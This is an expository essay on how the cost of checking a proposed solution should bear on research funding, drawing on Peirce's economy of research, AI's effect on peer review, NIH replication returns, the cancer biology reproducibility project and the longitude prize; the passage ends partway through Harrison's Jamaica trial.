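# The cost of checking a solution as a criterion for funding research

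## What it means to check a solution, and what it costs

When a researcher proposes an answer to a problem, somebody still has to check whether it is right. Checking can take a minute for an answer that took years to find, or decades for one that was written down in an afternoon. Governments, foundations and companies that fund research therefore have to decide how much weight to give the cost of checking an answer, relative to the cost of producing it, when they choose which problems to support.

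Factoring a number, which means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, is a simple example of the gap between finding a solution and checking it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. Dividing by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) succeeds on the twenty-third attempt, at 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8051. Pomerance, who later invented one of the leading factoring algorithms, missed the problem because he spent too long looking for a trick. The trick was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

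The gap between finding factors and checking them is much wider for larger numbers. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, using about 4,900 GPU-days of computation (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day). He announced the result by posting one of the factors online, which any laptop can check with a single division in well under a second.

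### The basic terms

A candidate solution is a proposed answer that nobody has yet confirmed. Its generation cost is the money, time and skilled labour needed to produce it, and its verification cost is what it takes, in the same terms, to find out whether it is right. The verifier is whatever does the checking, such as a referee, a computer program, an experiment, a clinical trial or an instrument. The verification ratio is the verification cost divided by the generation cost for the same problem. Factoring 8051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, and checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, so if each operation counts as one step, the ratio is 1/23. For a chemical compound that takes a week to propose and ten years to test on patients, the ratio is far above one.

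The ratio of checking work to solving work depends on both the problem and the methods available at the time. Anyone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can factor it about as fast as a checker can multiply 83 by 97. Pomerance also mentions a 129-digit number that a 1970s magazine column estimated would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years. A team factored it in 1994. Within two decades, finding the factors had come to take far less work, while checking them still took one multiplication, so the ratio rose.

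The number of checks a funder must pay for also depends on the hit rate, which is the share of candidate solutions that are correct. If one in fifty is correct, a funder who wants one right answer must expect to pay for about fifty checks. Some checks also produce false positives, which are wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. Checking by careful multiplication produces practically none, but a hurried referee or a short trial may produce many, and these later harm the work of people who relied on the verdict.

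### Why some checks are cheap and others dear

"8051 has factors other than 1 and itself" is a claim that something exists, so one example proves it. The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which is evidence that comes with a solution and makes it easy for others to check. 8053 is prime, but the claim that it has no such factors is about every smaller number, so no single multiplication can establish it. By the plain method, a checker has to divide 8053 by all 24 primes up to 89 and find that none divides it evenly. The checker can stop there because any factor above 89 would be paired with one below 89. Mathematicians can often avoid going case by case, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but somebody then has to check the proof.

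Observation can refute a claim about all future cases but cannot confirm it. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, in a passage that isidore.co reproduces from his *Collected Papers*, considered an ancient Greek who has never heard of tides, watches the sea rise every half-day on the Bay of Biscay, and concludes that it will do so for ever. One miss would refute him, but in Peirce's view his justification is the same whether he makes a dozen trials or one. His method is sure to expose an error eventually only if he never skips a day, because the exception may fall on the day he skips.

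Claims about the distant future have this difficulty and also take a long time to check. An engineer may argue very well that a nuclear waste store will stay sealed for ten thousand years, but spending more money won't let anyone observe the outcome sooner.

Claims about rare events are expensive to check because they take many trials. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A hundred uses without a failure are weak evidence, because a device that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would pass that test about 90% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the tester needs about 3,000 uses without a failure. For a claim of less than one failure in a million uses, the tester needs about three million.

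Confirming a solution and refuting one cost different amounts. A single counterexample can refute a claim about all cases, and a single multiplication can show that a proposed pair of factors is wrong. But refutation is not always so quick. In a 1901 manuscript on Hume and miracles, which appears online as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), Peirce remarked that getting rid of a single hypothesis often takes the whole working lives of several able men. When few candidates are right, most of the checking budget goes to wrong ones, so the cost of rejecting them matters more than the cost of confirming the right one.

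### What the cost consists of

Verification cost has several parts, and they behave differently as the number of candidates grows.

| Part of the cost | What it covers | How often somebody pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Hours of reading, recalculating and repeating | For every candidate, and again for every reader who will not rely on an earlier check |
| Scarce experts | The few people able to judge, and the work they put aside | For every candidate |
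| Equipment | An observatory, a particle collider, a proof-checking program | Mostly once; each further candidate adds running costs |
| Waiting time | Months or years before the outcome can appear | For every round of tests; several candidates can wait side by side |
| Residual error | Damage from wrong verdicts that survive the check | Whenever someone relies on a wrong verdict |

Equipment has to be paid for before the first check, so its cost per candidate solution falls as more candidates are checked with it. Of everything a check requires, waiting time is the hardest to reduce by spending more money.

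Most of the cost of checking an ordinary scientific paper is labour. Ma (2026) describes this work in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the assumptions, including unwritten ones, check that the evidence supports the claims, judge the methods, and keep track of the limitations. A paper's author organises the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. A small saving of work on each check therefore adds up across all those readers.

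Residual error never reaches zero, and reducing it gets steadily more expensive. Peirce worked this out for measurements in his 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (also reproduced at isidore.co). If the observations are independent, total cost rises with the square of the precision, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. He thought every line of research has an appropriate standard of certainty, beyond which further spending is useless. His example, in *The Evaluation of Exactitude* (online edition 2004), comes from the humorist John Phoenix, whose mock survey of the road from San Francisco to the Mission Dolores added a stretch he had measured at great expense to one whose length a driver had guessed. Measuring the first stretch more precisely could not make the total reliable. A funder makes the same mistake by paying for near-certainty about one step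 in an argument while the next step is still a guess.

### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce spent much of his career measuring gravity for the United States Coast Survey, and the 1879 note seems to reflect the limits on his observing time. In its worked example, he considers how long to swing a pendulum with the heavy end up and how long with the heavy end down. The general problem is how to add the most valuable knowledge with a given amount of money, time and energy. He proposed comparing studies by their "economic urgency", the ratio of the usefulness of the next small improvement in knowledge to its cost.

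A study becomes less urgent as it proceeds, because early improvements are cheap and valuable while later ones cost more and add less. In *Economy of Research* (online edition 2004), Peirce turned this into a rule for dividing a budget. Money goes first to the study with the highest return, until its next step is worth no more than the first step in another. The money then supports both together until their returns fall to that of a third, and so on.

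Suppose successive grants of equal size to study A would return 10, 6 and 3 units of value, and the same grants to study B would return 7, 5 and 2. A funder with four grants should give the first to A, the second to B, the third to A and the fourth to B, because each grant then goes where it returns the most. If the funder gave the first three grants to A because it looked better at the start, the third would return 3 units, while a second grant to B would have returned 5.

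Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads Peirce's note as an economic model of how to select research projects, and thinks there is a case for calling it the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. That is a large claim, but the note did anticipate how economists now reason about budgets, by comparing what the last unit of money spent achieves in each place.

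Peirce discusses verification most directly in the eighth of his 1903 Lowell Lectures, in the manuscript transcribed at FromThePage. The lecture is about abduction, his word for the step in which an inquirer picks a hypothesis to test. Proposals for hypotheses, he said, "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while verifying each one takes so much time, energy and money that economy overrides every other consideration. Money spent on one test also can't be spent on other ideas. He concluded that a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test should go before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems a good deal less likely.

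The rule of testing the quicker hypothesis first can save time even when that hypothesis is less likely to be right. Suppose the quick hypothesis takes 3 days to test and has a 10% chance of being right, while the slow one takes 30 days and has a 50% chance. Starting with the quick one takes 3 days, plus another 30 in nine cases out of ten, for an average of 30 days. Starting with the slow one takes 30 days, plus another 3 half the time, for an average of 31.5. Testing the quick hypothesis first therefore takes less time on average, although it is only one-fifth as likely to be right, and this would remain true until it was one-tenth as likely.

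Another reason Peirce discounted likelihood was that he considered most judgements of it subjective and worth little. He made an exception for extreme cases backed by good evidence. For example, he would have told a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold that he had no time to make gold. The rule also requires someone to estimate the cost of a test before running it, and such estimates can be badly wrong. *On "The Economy of Research"* (2018) concludes from Peirce's writings that working scientists have a duty to make these estimates.

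Funders cannot simply adopt this rule, because Peirce was ordering rival explanations of the same facts, where ruling out a wrong one leaves fewer to consider. Funders choose among different problems, whose answers differ in value. Peirce's own list of what economy depends on, in the same volume of the *Collected Papers*, includes cost, the value of the thing proposed, and its effect on other projects. Asked how to spend an unrestricted research fund, he favored continuing existing work while its trained staff and instruments lasted, rather than funding whatever was quickest to test. He would have put most of the new money into new fields, because they would probably be more profitable and stay so for longer.

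All this depended on an assumption about how often people guess right. In the 1901 manuscript, Peirce wrote that when there are innumerable possible hypotheses and each is expensive to test, people would do better to give up the inquiry unless they can trust the human mind to guess right without very many trials. He thought they could. He believed that on fundamental questions, after proper analysis, science had seldom needed more than two or three hypotheses from a first-rate mind before finding the right one.

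### The effect of AI on the two costs

The mathematician Terence Tao said in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Terence Tao*, 2026) that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas down to almost zero, much as the internet did with the cost of communication. He said the bottleneck was now verifying ideas and judging which ones advance a subject. Scientists can debate a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they cannot do that for a thousand papers a day. Tao said journals were already reporting a flood of AI-generated submissions.

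He also said that in systematic trials on the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, an AI tool solved any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. If every attempt ended in a claimed solution, a checker would have to check 50 to 100 of them for each correct one, compared with Peirce's two or three. There would be fewer to check if some attempts ended without a claimed solution. The success rate is for tools from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

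Ma explains why institutions that once coped well enough struggle when papers become easy to generate. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, data and months of revision, which kept out a good deal of weak work, so peer review didn't have to be perfect. AI has removed much of the effort of writing papers without a comparable cut in the effort of checking them. A research community can keep up only while the time needed to check one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the hours its members can give. If the number of papers doubles, reviewers must halve the time they spend on each or leave half of them unread. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference, which suggests that some reviewers are already using AI to save time.

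Ma doubts that better AI will repair the damage, even if stronger systems make fewer errors and catch more. One reason is that paper mills, low-effort authors and institutions that depend on publication counts gain from anything that passes for research, and they can keep using cheap, unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Peirce wrote in 1879 that his theory assumed investigators wanted the truth, and that the economics are entirely different for those who want personal distinction. Ma's other reason is that better generation lets one person produce many more papers, whereas a checker has to apply better verification to each paper separately, and a complex scientific claim is hard to divide among many checkers.

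The point about incentives shows that better generators will not help much, but it is weaker against better verifiers, since a paper mill gains nothing from junk that a cheap and accurate checker rejects. The point about scale applies to long arguments in prose, but not to proofs that a computer can check line by line, because thousands of those checks can run at once. Some of Ma's evidence is also ageing. The finding that language models cannot reliably spot errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback dates from 2024 and concerns much weaker models than today's.

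Ma proposes that authors do more work so that reviewers can do less. Authors would submit each paper with a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers could inspect one piece at a time. Ma acknowledges that nobody has yet fully tested whether blueprints save reviewers work, and that a dishonest author could fabricate a blueprint as easily as a paper.

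The political scientist Ryan Briggs (2026), in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, is more hopeful about checking. Briggs assesses a claim by asking three questions: whether it is coherent, whether the researchers tested it properly, and whether the result would hold up on new data. Answering the first two mostly means working with existing information, such as reading the argument, running the code and trying other reasonable analyses, and Briggs expects AI to automate much of this work soon. Briggs also expects much of the flood of new, easily produced research to be good, and so thinks it would be a mistake to treat it as spam and charge authors for review.

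AI can cheaply re-test a claim on new data when the claim rests on a survey that runs every year anyway, but not when it rests on a field experiment, because someone has to go out and collect the data. Briggs expects AI to make it harder in the near term to tell which claims deserve trust, because plausible papers will multiply faster than replications. According to Briggs, statistically significant published estimates in political science are already inflated to about three times the size that replications find.

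Briggs's division probably matters more to a funder than whether checking in general will get cheaper. AI can reduce the labour of reading, recalculating and searching for errors, but it can do much less to shorten a trial or lower the price of an instrument. If both costs change as Briggs expects, checks that consist of handling information will become cheaper, while those that need new observations will cost about as much as before, with more candidate solutions waiting to be checked.

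## How the cost of checking enters the value of a project

A funder gains more from cheaper ideas when generating ideas made up a larger share of the project's cost. Five quantities are enough to calculate this gain. Let *g* be the generation cost of one candidate solution, *c* its verification cost, *p* the hit rate, *V* the value of a right answer, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one. The examples below are invented, and their amounts are in thousands of dollars unless otherwise stated.

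### The cost of a confirmed answer

Suppose a team produces a candidate solution, checks it, and starts again if the candidate is wrong. Assume that the check never errs and that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success. Each attempt costs *g* + *c*, and the team needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost of a confirmed answer is (*g* + *c*)/*p*. If an attempt costs 100 and one candidate in five is right, the team should expect to spend 500. The search is worth starting when *V* is larger than the expected cost or, equivalently, when *pV* is larger than *g* + *c*. A funder who cannot afford every such project would follow Peirce's rule and start with the highest return per dollar.

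So the two costs affect a project's value today only through their sum, and the verification ratio doesn't matter. With *g* = 90 and *c* = 10 the ratio is 1/9, and with *g* = 10 and *c* = 90 it is 9, but an attempt costs 100 either way. If the hit rates and the value of the answers are also the same, a funder who expects neither cost to change has no reason to prefer one project to the other.

The verification ratio, *r*, starts to matter when generation gets cheaper. If an attempt costs 100, a tenfold fall in *g* cuts that to 19 when generation accounts for 90 of the 100, but only to 91 when it accounts for 10. Even if generation were free, an attempt would still cost *c*, so cheaper generation can divide the cost by at most 1 + 1/*r*. This limit is a 90% fall when *r* is 1/9 and a 10% fall when *r* is 9.

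Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process saves no more than that part's share of the total time. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies it to biomedical research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest goes on things like winning a grant (12 to 18 months), breeding mice, recruiting patients and waiting for ethics boards. The 5% is an illustration, not a measurement, and some of these delays come before there is anything to check. But Blekhman also describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, that seems to have drawn the same conclusion. It announced a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To reach that speed, it spent its money on lowering *c* by building its own animal facility,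 getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

Generating candidates more cheaply can raise the total cost of a correct answer if fewer of the candidates are correct. In the table below, replacing a careful team with an AI system cuts the cost of producing a candidate from 90 to 1, but the share of candidates that are correct falls from one in five to one in fifty.

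| Source of candidates | *g* | *c* | *p* | Expected spending on generation | Expected spending on checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 90 | 10 | 0.2 | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Cheap system | 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 50 | 500 | 550 |

The total rises by a tenth, although generating a candidate now costs almost nothing. The cheap system would be the better choice if its hit rate were above 2.2%, so a small error in estimating *p* could reverse the decision. Most of the money now goes to checking candidates instead of generating them. A funder who switches to the cheap system but keeps the old budget for checking can pay for only a tenth of the checks required.

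### What a check is worth

Checking every candidate solution isn't always the right policy. Once a candidate exists, the cost of generating it is already spent, and the funder can drop it, act on it unchecked, or check it and act only if it is right. If *p* is the probability that the candidate is right, *V* the value of acting on a right one, and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, then dropping it returns nothing, acting on it unchecked returns *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and checking it first returns *pV* on average, minus the cost of the check.

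A perfect check is worth the smaller of *pV* and (1 − *p*)*L*, which is how much it improves on the better of the other two options. If the funder would otherwise have dropped the candidate, the check lets them use it if it is right, which is worth *pV* on average. If the funder would otherwise have gone ahead, the check lets them avoid a loss if the candidate is wrong, which is worth (1 − *p*)*L* on average.

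If *V* = 1,000 and *L* = 500, acting unchecked at a hit rate of 20% would lose 200 on average, so the funder would drop the candidate, and a check is worth 200. At 60%, acting unchecked would gain 400, and a check is again worth 200, but now because it avoids losses. The value of a check peaks at 333 when the hit rate is one-third, where acting unchecked breaks even. At 95%, a check is worth only 25, so a funder who would have to pay 30 for it should act without it, and whether the candidate can be checked makes no difference to that funder.

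A candidate nobody can check is still worth acting on when *pV* exceeds (1 − *p*)*L*. With the values above, this is true for any hit rate over one-third. If the funder can limit the loss to 50, perhaps by trying the answer on a small scale first, a hit rate of 5% is enough. An uncheckable project can also beat a checkable one. With *g* = 90 and a hit rate of 60%, an attempt at an uncheckable problem returns 400 − 90 = 310 on average. If a checkable problem has the same *V* and *g*, a check costing 10 and a hit rate of 20%, an attempt at it returns 200 − 100 = 100 on average.

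The weak point in this argument is the 60% hit rate. People estimate hit rates from past results that have been checked, and a field that can't check its answers has few of these. The formula is sound, but the hit rate a funder puts into it may reflect little more than the applicants' confidence.

### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks also make mistakes, and a larger share of the candidates they accept are wrong when the hit rate is low. Suppose a check accepts 95% of right candidates (its sensitivity) and 5% of wrong ones. With a hit rate of 20%, 200 out of 1,000 candidates are right. The check accepts 190 of them and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so an accepted candidate is right 83% of the time. With a hit rate of 2%, the same check accepts 19 of the 20 right candidates and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so an accepted candidate is right only 28% of the time.

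At that point the check may be worth nothing, however accurate it sounds, because its result may not change the funder's decision. With *V* = 1,000 and *L* = 500, acting on a candidate that is 28% likely to be right has an expected gain of about 280 and an expected loss of about 360, so the funder should drop the candidate even after it has passed the check.

A second check helps a great deal and takes little extra work, because only the 68 accepted candidates need it. If its errors are independent of the first check's, about 18 right candidates and 2 or 3 wrong ones survive, so about 88% of the survivors are right. Independence is hard to achieve, however, since two referees who learned the same methods may miss the same mistake, and running the same program twice adds nothing.

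A less accurate check is sometimes the better one to encourage. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model a journal that can reward researchers only by publishing their work. In one example, a drug study can compare treated patients with either a new placebo group or a control group assembled from old medical records, which is cheaper but less accurate. If the placebo design costs researchers little, the journal can require it. Above a certain cost, researchers will use it only if the journal promises to publish even results that don't deserve readers' attention, and the journal may then do better to accept the cheaper design. This conclusion is weaker for a funder, because it can pay for the placebo group.

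### When to build a better verifier

A funder can also spend money on the checking method itself. Suppose $2 million would build a verifier that cuts the cost of each check from $20,000 to $500. At a saving of $19,500 per check, it pays for itself after 103 candidates. Those candidates would include about two right answers at a hit rate of 2%, and about 21 at a hit rate of 20%. A new verifier therefore pays for itself after fewer right answers when most candidates are wrong, provided it makes no more mistakes than the old method. It pays for itself sooner if many projects share it, as physicists share a particle collider.

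The cost of checking also affects which way of generating candidates is best. The careful team spends $90,000 per candidate and has a 20% hit rate, while the cheap system spends $1,000 and has a 2% hit rate. When a check costs $20,000, a confirmed answer costs $550,000 from the team and $1,050,000 from the system, so the team is the better choice. When the new verifier lowers the cost of a check to $500, the cost per confirmed answer falls by 18% to $452,500 for the team and by 93% to $75,000 for the system, which makes the system the better choice in this example.

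### Replication at the NIH

Replication, the repetition of published studies, is a good test for the model because people have estimated most of the model's quantities. At his confirmation hearing for Secretary of Health and Human Services, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spend at least 20% of its budget on replication, which would be almost $10 billion a year. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) calculates how much would be justified.

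Its measure is the return on a replication compared with spending the same money on new research:

return = (chance of overturning the study × work spared × cost per paper) ÷ cost of the replication

The work spared is the number of later papers that researchers would otherwise have built on the wrong result. A return of 1 means that replication does as much good as new research.

A typical large NIH grant pays about $2.4 million and yields about eight papers, so a paper costs about $300,000. The Institute puts the cost of a replication at $75,000, so the verification ratio is one-quarter. It uses 11% as the chance of overturning a study, based on 110 reports in which other researchers reran or varied the original analysis. Those researchers overturned the paper's conclusions 3.5% of the time and substantially weakened them another 16.5%, and the Institute counts half of the weakened cases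 as overturned.

Estimating the work spared requires knowing how often papers are cited and how much those citations matter. The median paper in medicine or biology receives about 50 citations in 15 years, almost half of them within six years of publication. A failed replication reduces later citations by about 10% in the first year and about 35% after a few years. Most citations could also be dropped without changing the study that cites them. In a survey, researchers said that about 7.5% of their citations to papers with 50 citations reflected a major influence on their own study, and another 2% a very major one. The Institute assumes that removing a major influence would change the later study by 25%, and removing a very major one would change it by 85%.

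The table shows results for replications that appear three years after the original paper. The figures for work spared are back-calculated from the Institute's returns.

| Citations expected in 15 years | Chance of overturning the study | Work spared if it is overturned | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (median) | 11% | 0.36 papers | 0.16 |
| 200 (about the 80th percentile) | 20% | 1.7 papers | 1.36 |
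| 600 (about the 95th percentile) | 33% | 5.8 papers | 7.77 |

A failed replication of the median paper saves about $109,000 of work, but such replications fail only 11% of the time, so spending $75,000 on one yields an average benefit of $12,000. The return is proportional to the chance of overturning the study, so even if half of all median papers were wrong, it would be only $0.73 per dollar spent. To justify its cost, a replication must test a paper that other people will build on.

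The Institute's formula is a version of (1 − *p*)*L*, because researchers rarely wait for a replication before they use a result, so the value of the check lies almost entirely in stopping the use of wrong results. Unlike the simple model, which assumed that everyone follows the verdict, the formula also accounts for the fact that most citations continue after a failed replication. If researchers immediately stopped building on overturned results, the returns would be nearly four times as high.

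To estimate a budget from this, the Institute for Progress simulated papers with varying citations and reliability. About 7% had a return above 1.5, which would be about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers that NIH grants produce each year. Replicating those 9,000 would cost $675 million, or 1.4% of the NIH budget. That share is far below Kennedy's 20%, but the amount is much more than the roughly $20 million that the Institute thinks biomedical replication received over the past decade.

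The 1.4% figure depends on somebody identifying those 9,000 papers soon after publication, before their citations arrive and before anyone knows which are wrong. The Institute suggests letting scientists vote or place bounties on results they distrust, since graduate students and postdocs often know which findings don't hold up. The existing NIH scheme instead takes proposals from the researchers who did the original study, who have little to gain if the replication succeeds and much to lose if it fails. The formula also counts only wasted research, not harm to patients from wrong results, so it probably undervalues replications of studies that doctors act on.

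### What the cancer biology project cost

The Institute based its replication cost on the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which the nonprofit Center for Open Science ran with Science Exchange, a marketplace for laboratory services, from 2013 to 2020. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation paid for it with a $1.3 million grant, according to the Center for Open Science's *Reproducibility Project* page. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and finished 50 experiments from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

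The cost per paper rose at every stage. In an appendix, Errington and colleagues report that they budgeted $25,000 at the start. The estimate was $35,750 when peer review of the plans began and $42,017 when data collection began, and the final average was $52,574. Partway through the project, Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that it was cutting its target from 50 papers to 37 because of the cost. The experiments cost $1,524,640 in all, not counting donated materials, discounts from laboratories or the staff who managed the project.

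Even the final average of $52,574 understates the cost of a verdict. Dividing the total by that figure gives 29, the number of papers whose plans passed peer review, but six of those papers yielded no finished experiment. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, the team stopped work on four papers without any results, and unexpected difficulties left two more incomplete. The cost was about $66,000 per paper with at least one finished experiment. The simple model assumes that every check ends in a verdict. If only a fraction *q* of them do, the cost of a verdict is *c*/*q*.

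Much of the expense came from what the original authors had left out of their papers. None of the 193 experiments was described well enough to repeat without asking for details, and for 32% of them the original authors were no help at all or didn't answer. In one case the team needed a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that the original authors had agreed to share, but the legal agreement between the institutions was still not final after more than a year, so the team remade the plasmid itself. Recording a method while doing the work costs much less than reconstructing it years later, so a funder could lower *c* by paying for better records when it pays for *g*.

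The average replication took 197 weeks, or nearly four years, from the choice of paper to the acceptance of the results. The experiments took 90 of those weeks, and most of the rest went to design, peer review and writing. Delay lowers the Institute's returns because a later result saves less work. For the paper with 200 expected citations, the return falls from 1.36 if the replication appears three years after publication to 0.71 if it appears after six. At the cancer project's pace, a funder who picked such a paper a year after publication would get the result in the fifth year, near the point where the replication stops paying for itself.

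Whether an effect counted as replicated also depended on the standard. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared replications of 158 effects, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours, with the original results. The median size of the positive effects was 85% smaller in the replications. In the replications, 79% of the original positive effects pointed the same way. Only 43% of the original positive effects with a suitable statistical test were significant in the same direction, where the team would have expected about 87% if the original results had been accurate. Overall, 46% of the effects, positive and null, passed at least three of five yes-or-no criteria.

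Errington and colleagues caution that a failed replication doesn't disprove a finding, because the second team may have made a mistake or the effect may need conditions nobody has identified. A successful one doesn't prove the finding either, since both experiments may share a flaw. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) compare laboratory cancer research to a diagnostic machine that decides which treatments go on to clinical trials. The project's results suggest that this machine passes many findings that don't hold up, but Kane and Kimmelman note that nobody yet knows how often it rejects treatments that would have worked.

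The case for paying to check a result is strongest when the next step costs far more. Errington and colleagues recall that the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in a mouse model in which earlier studies had reported benefits, and none worked. Eight of those drugs also failed in clinical trials, which cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients. Repeating a mouse study probably costs a small fraction of what such a trial does.

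### What the model leaves out

The formula (*g* + *c*)/*p* gives a wrong candidate no value, which is often too harsh. The cancer team put its remade plasmid in a public repository, so other laboratories can now order it regardless of what the replication showed. A failed attempt at a proof can also contain a method that works elsewhere. A funder should subtract the value of such by-products from the cost of each attempt.

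The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which ignores what the team learns from its failures. If the chance starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points after each failure, the team needs 3.7 attempts on average instead of ten. Learning from failures therefore favours checks that explain what went wrong over checks that return only a yes or no, and quick checks over slow ones.

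Time is also missing. Suppose a test takes ten years, one candidate in five is right, and the funder tests them one after another. Finding a right one takes 50 years on average, and at 3% interest a benefit 50 years away is worth only 23% of the same benefit today. Testing five candidates at once gives a 67% chance of finding a right one after ten years, but the funder must pay for all five tests even if the first candidate is right.

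The most serious omission is that nobody knows the hit rate, *p*. Suppose an attempt costs 100, and the hit rate is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. The average hit rate is 11%, which suggests a cost of 909 per answer. But the expected cost is 500 at the higher rate and 5,000 at the lower one, which average 2,750. A team that commits to continuing until it succeeds is therefore taking a much bigger risk than the average hit rate suggests.

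The remedy is for the funder to decide after each verdict whether to pay for another attempt. If a right answer is worth 1,000, the first attempt is worth making, because an 11% chance of 1,000 is worth 110. Each failure makes the lower hit rate more likely. After two failures, the average chance of success has dropped to about 9%, so the next attempt is worth only 92, which is less than it costs, and the funder should stop. The funder can decide this way only if each verdict arrives before the money for the next attempt is due. With a ten-year test, a funder may have paid for many attempts before learning that the problem was the hard kind.

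### Problems of unknown difficulty

For big problems, funders may be unable to estimate even a range for the hit rate. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from total spending instead. He assumes that nobody knows how much work a problem needs, and that each doubling of the total spent so far is equally likely to bring the solution, up to some limit. He also assumes that the problem would probably be solved eventually without the extra money, so another dollar mainly brings the solution forward. If a field spends *R* dollars a year, one more dollar brings the solution forward by about 1/*R* of a year.

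With a few more simplifications, such as steadily growing budgets, the value of an extra dollar is *qB*/(*R* ln *m*), where *B* is the yearly benefit of having the solution, *R* is yearly spending, and ln is the natural logarithm. Total spending might have to grow to *m* times its present level, and *q* is the chance of success by then. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumes a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success before total spending has grown a hundredfold, which gives $22 of benefit per extra dollar. He offers these inputs as an illustration, and thinks the simplifications alone could make such an estimate wrong by a factor of two or three.

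Because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the difficulty, even a large error about difficulty changes it fairly little. If fusion might need 10,000 times the present total instead of 100 times, and the chance of success by then were still 50%, an extra dollar would return $11, half the earlier estimate. An error in the benefit or in current spending changes the estimate proportionally. Cotton-Barratt concludes that how tractable a problem is may matter less than how large and how neglected it is.

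The cost of checking fits into the same formula. If checking fusion designs doubled the spending that might be needed, from 100 to 200 times the present total, the return would fall from $22 to $19. This small drop suggests that expensive checking is a weak reason to avoid an important and neglected problem. But the calculation depends on people recognising the solution and starting to use it. If they can't tell a working answer from a failed one, that lowers *q* and *B*, and halving either of those halves the return.

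## The longitude prize and its tests at sea

In 1714 the British Parliament tried to settle in advance how people would recognise a solution to the problem of finding longitude at sea. Sailors could find their latitude (how far north or south they were) but had no good way to find their longitude (how far east or west). The Longitude Act, in the extract printed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Inventors*, promised £10,000 for a method accurate to 60 nautical miles, £15,000 for one accurate to 40, and £20,000 for one accurate to 30. According to XNATMAP's *The Longitude Reward*, half the money was for a method that worked within 80 nautical miles of the shore, and half for one that stayed accurate on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), a newsletter from the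 American Institute of Physics.

In 1764, a watch by the self-taught clockmaker John Harrison passed this test by giving a ship's longitude on arrival to within 30 miles. Although the test seems easy to apply, the Board of Longitude, which judged the reward, didn't pay him in full, and the dispute lasted another nine years.

### How a clock gives longitude

The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west. A navigator can find the local time from the sun and compare it with a clock set to the time at the home port. If the clock reads 3 p.m. when it is noon on the ship, the ship is 45 degrees west of port. A degree contains 60 arcminutes, so every four seconds of clock error shifts the calculated longitude by one arcminute, which is one nautical mile at the equator and slightly less in the West Indies.

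For the top reward, a clock could therefore be wrong by about two minutes at the end of the voyage, or just under three seconds a day over six weeks. Harrison explained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767) that a watch that gains the same amount every day is just as useful as one that runs at exactly the right speed, because the navigator can subtract the gain. He called this constant gain or loss the rate of the watch's going.

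### Jamaica and the undeclared rate

Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a large watch now called H4, had its first official trial on a voyage to Jamaica, where his son William landed with it in January 1762. According to an article in the sailing magazine Ocean Navigator, the watch was more than three minutes out after 81 days, too much for the top reward. A 1763 pamphlet, probably by Harrison's supporter James Short, reported an error of only 5.1 seconds. The watch had lost 24 seconds in nine days at Portsmouth, or 2.66 seconds a day, and the pamphlet corrected for this loss over the 81 days.

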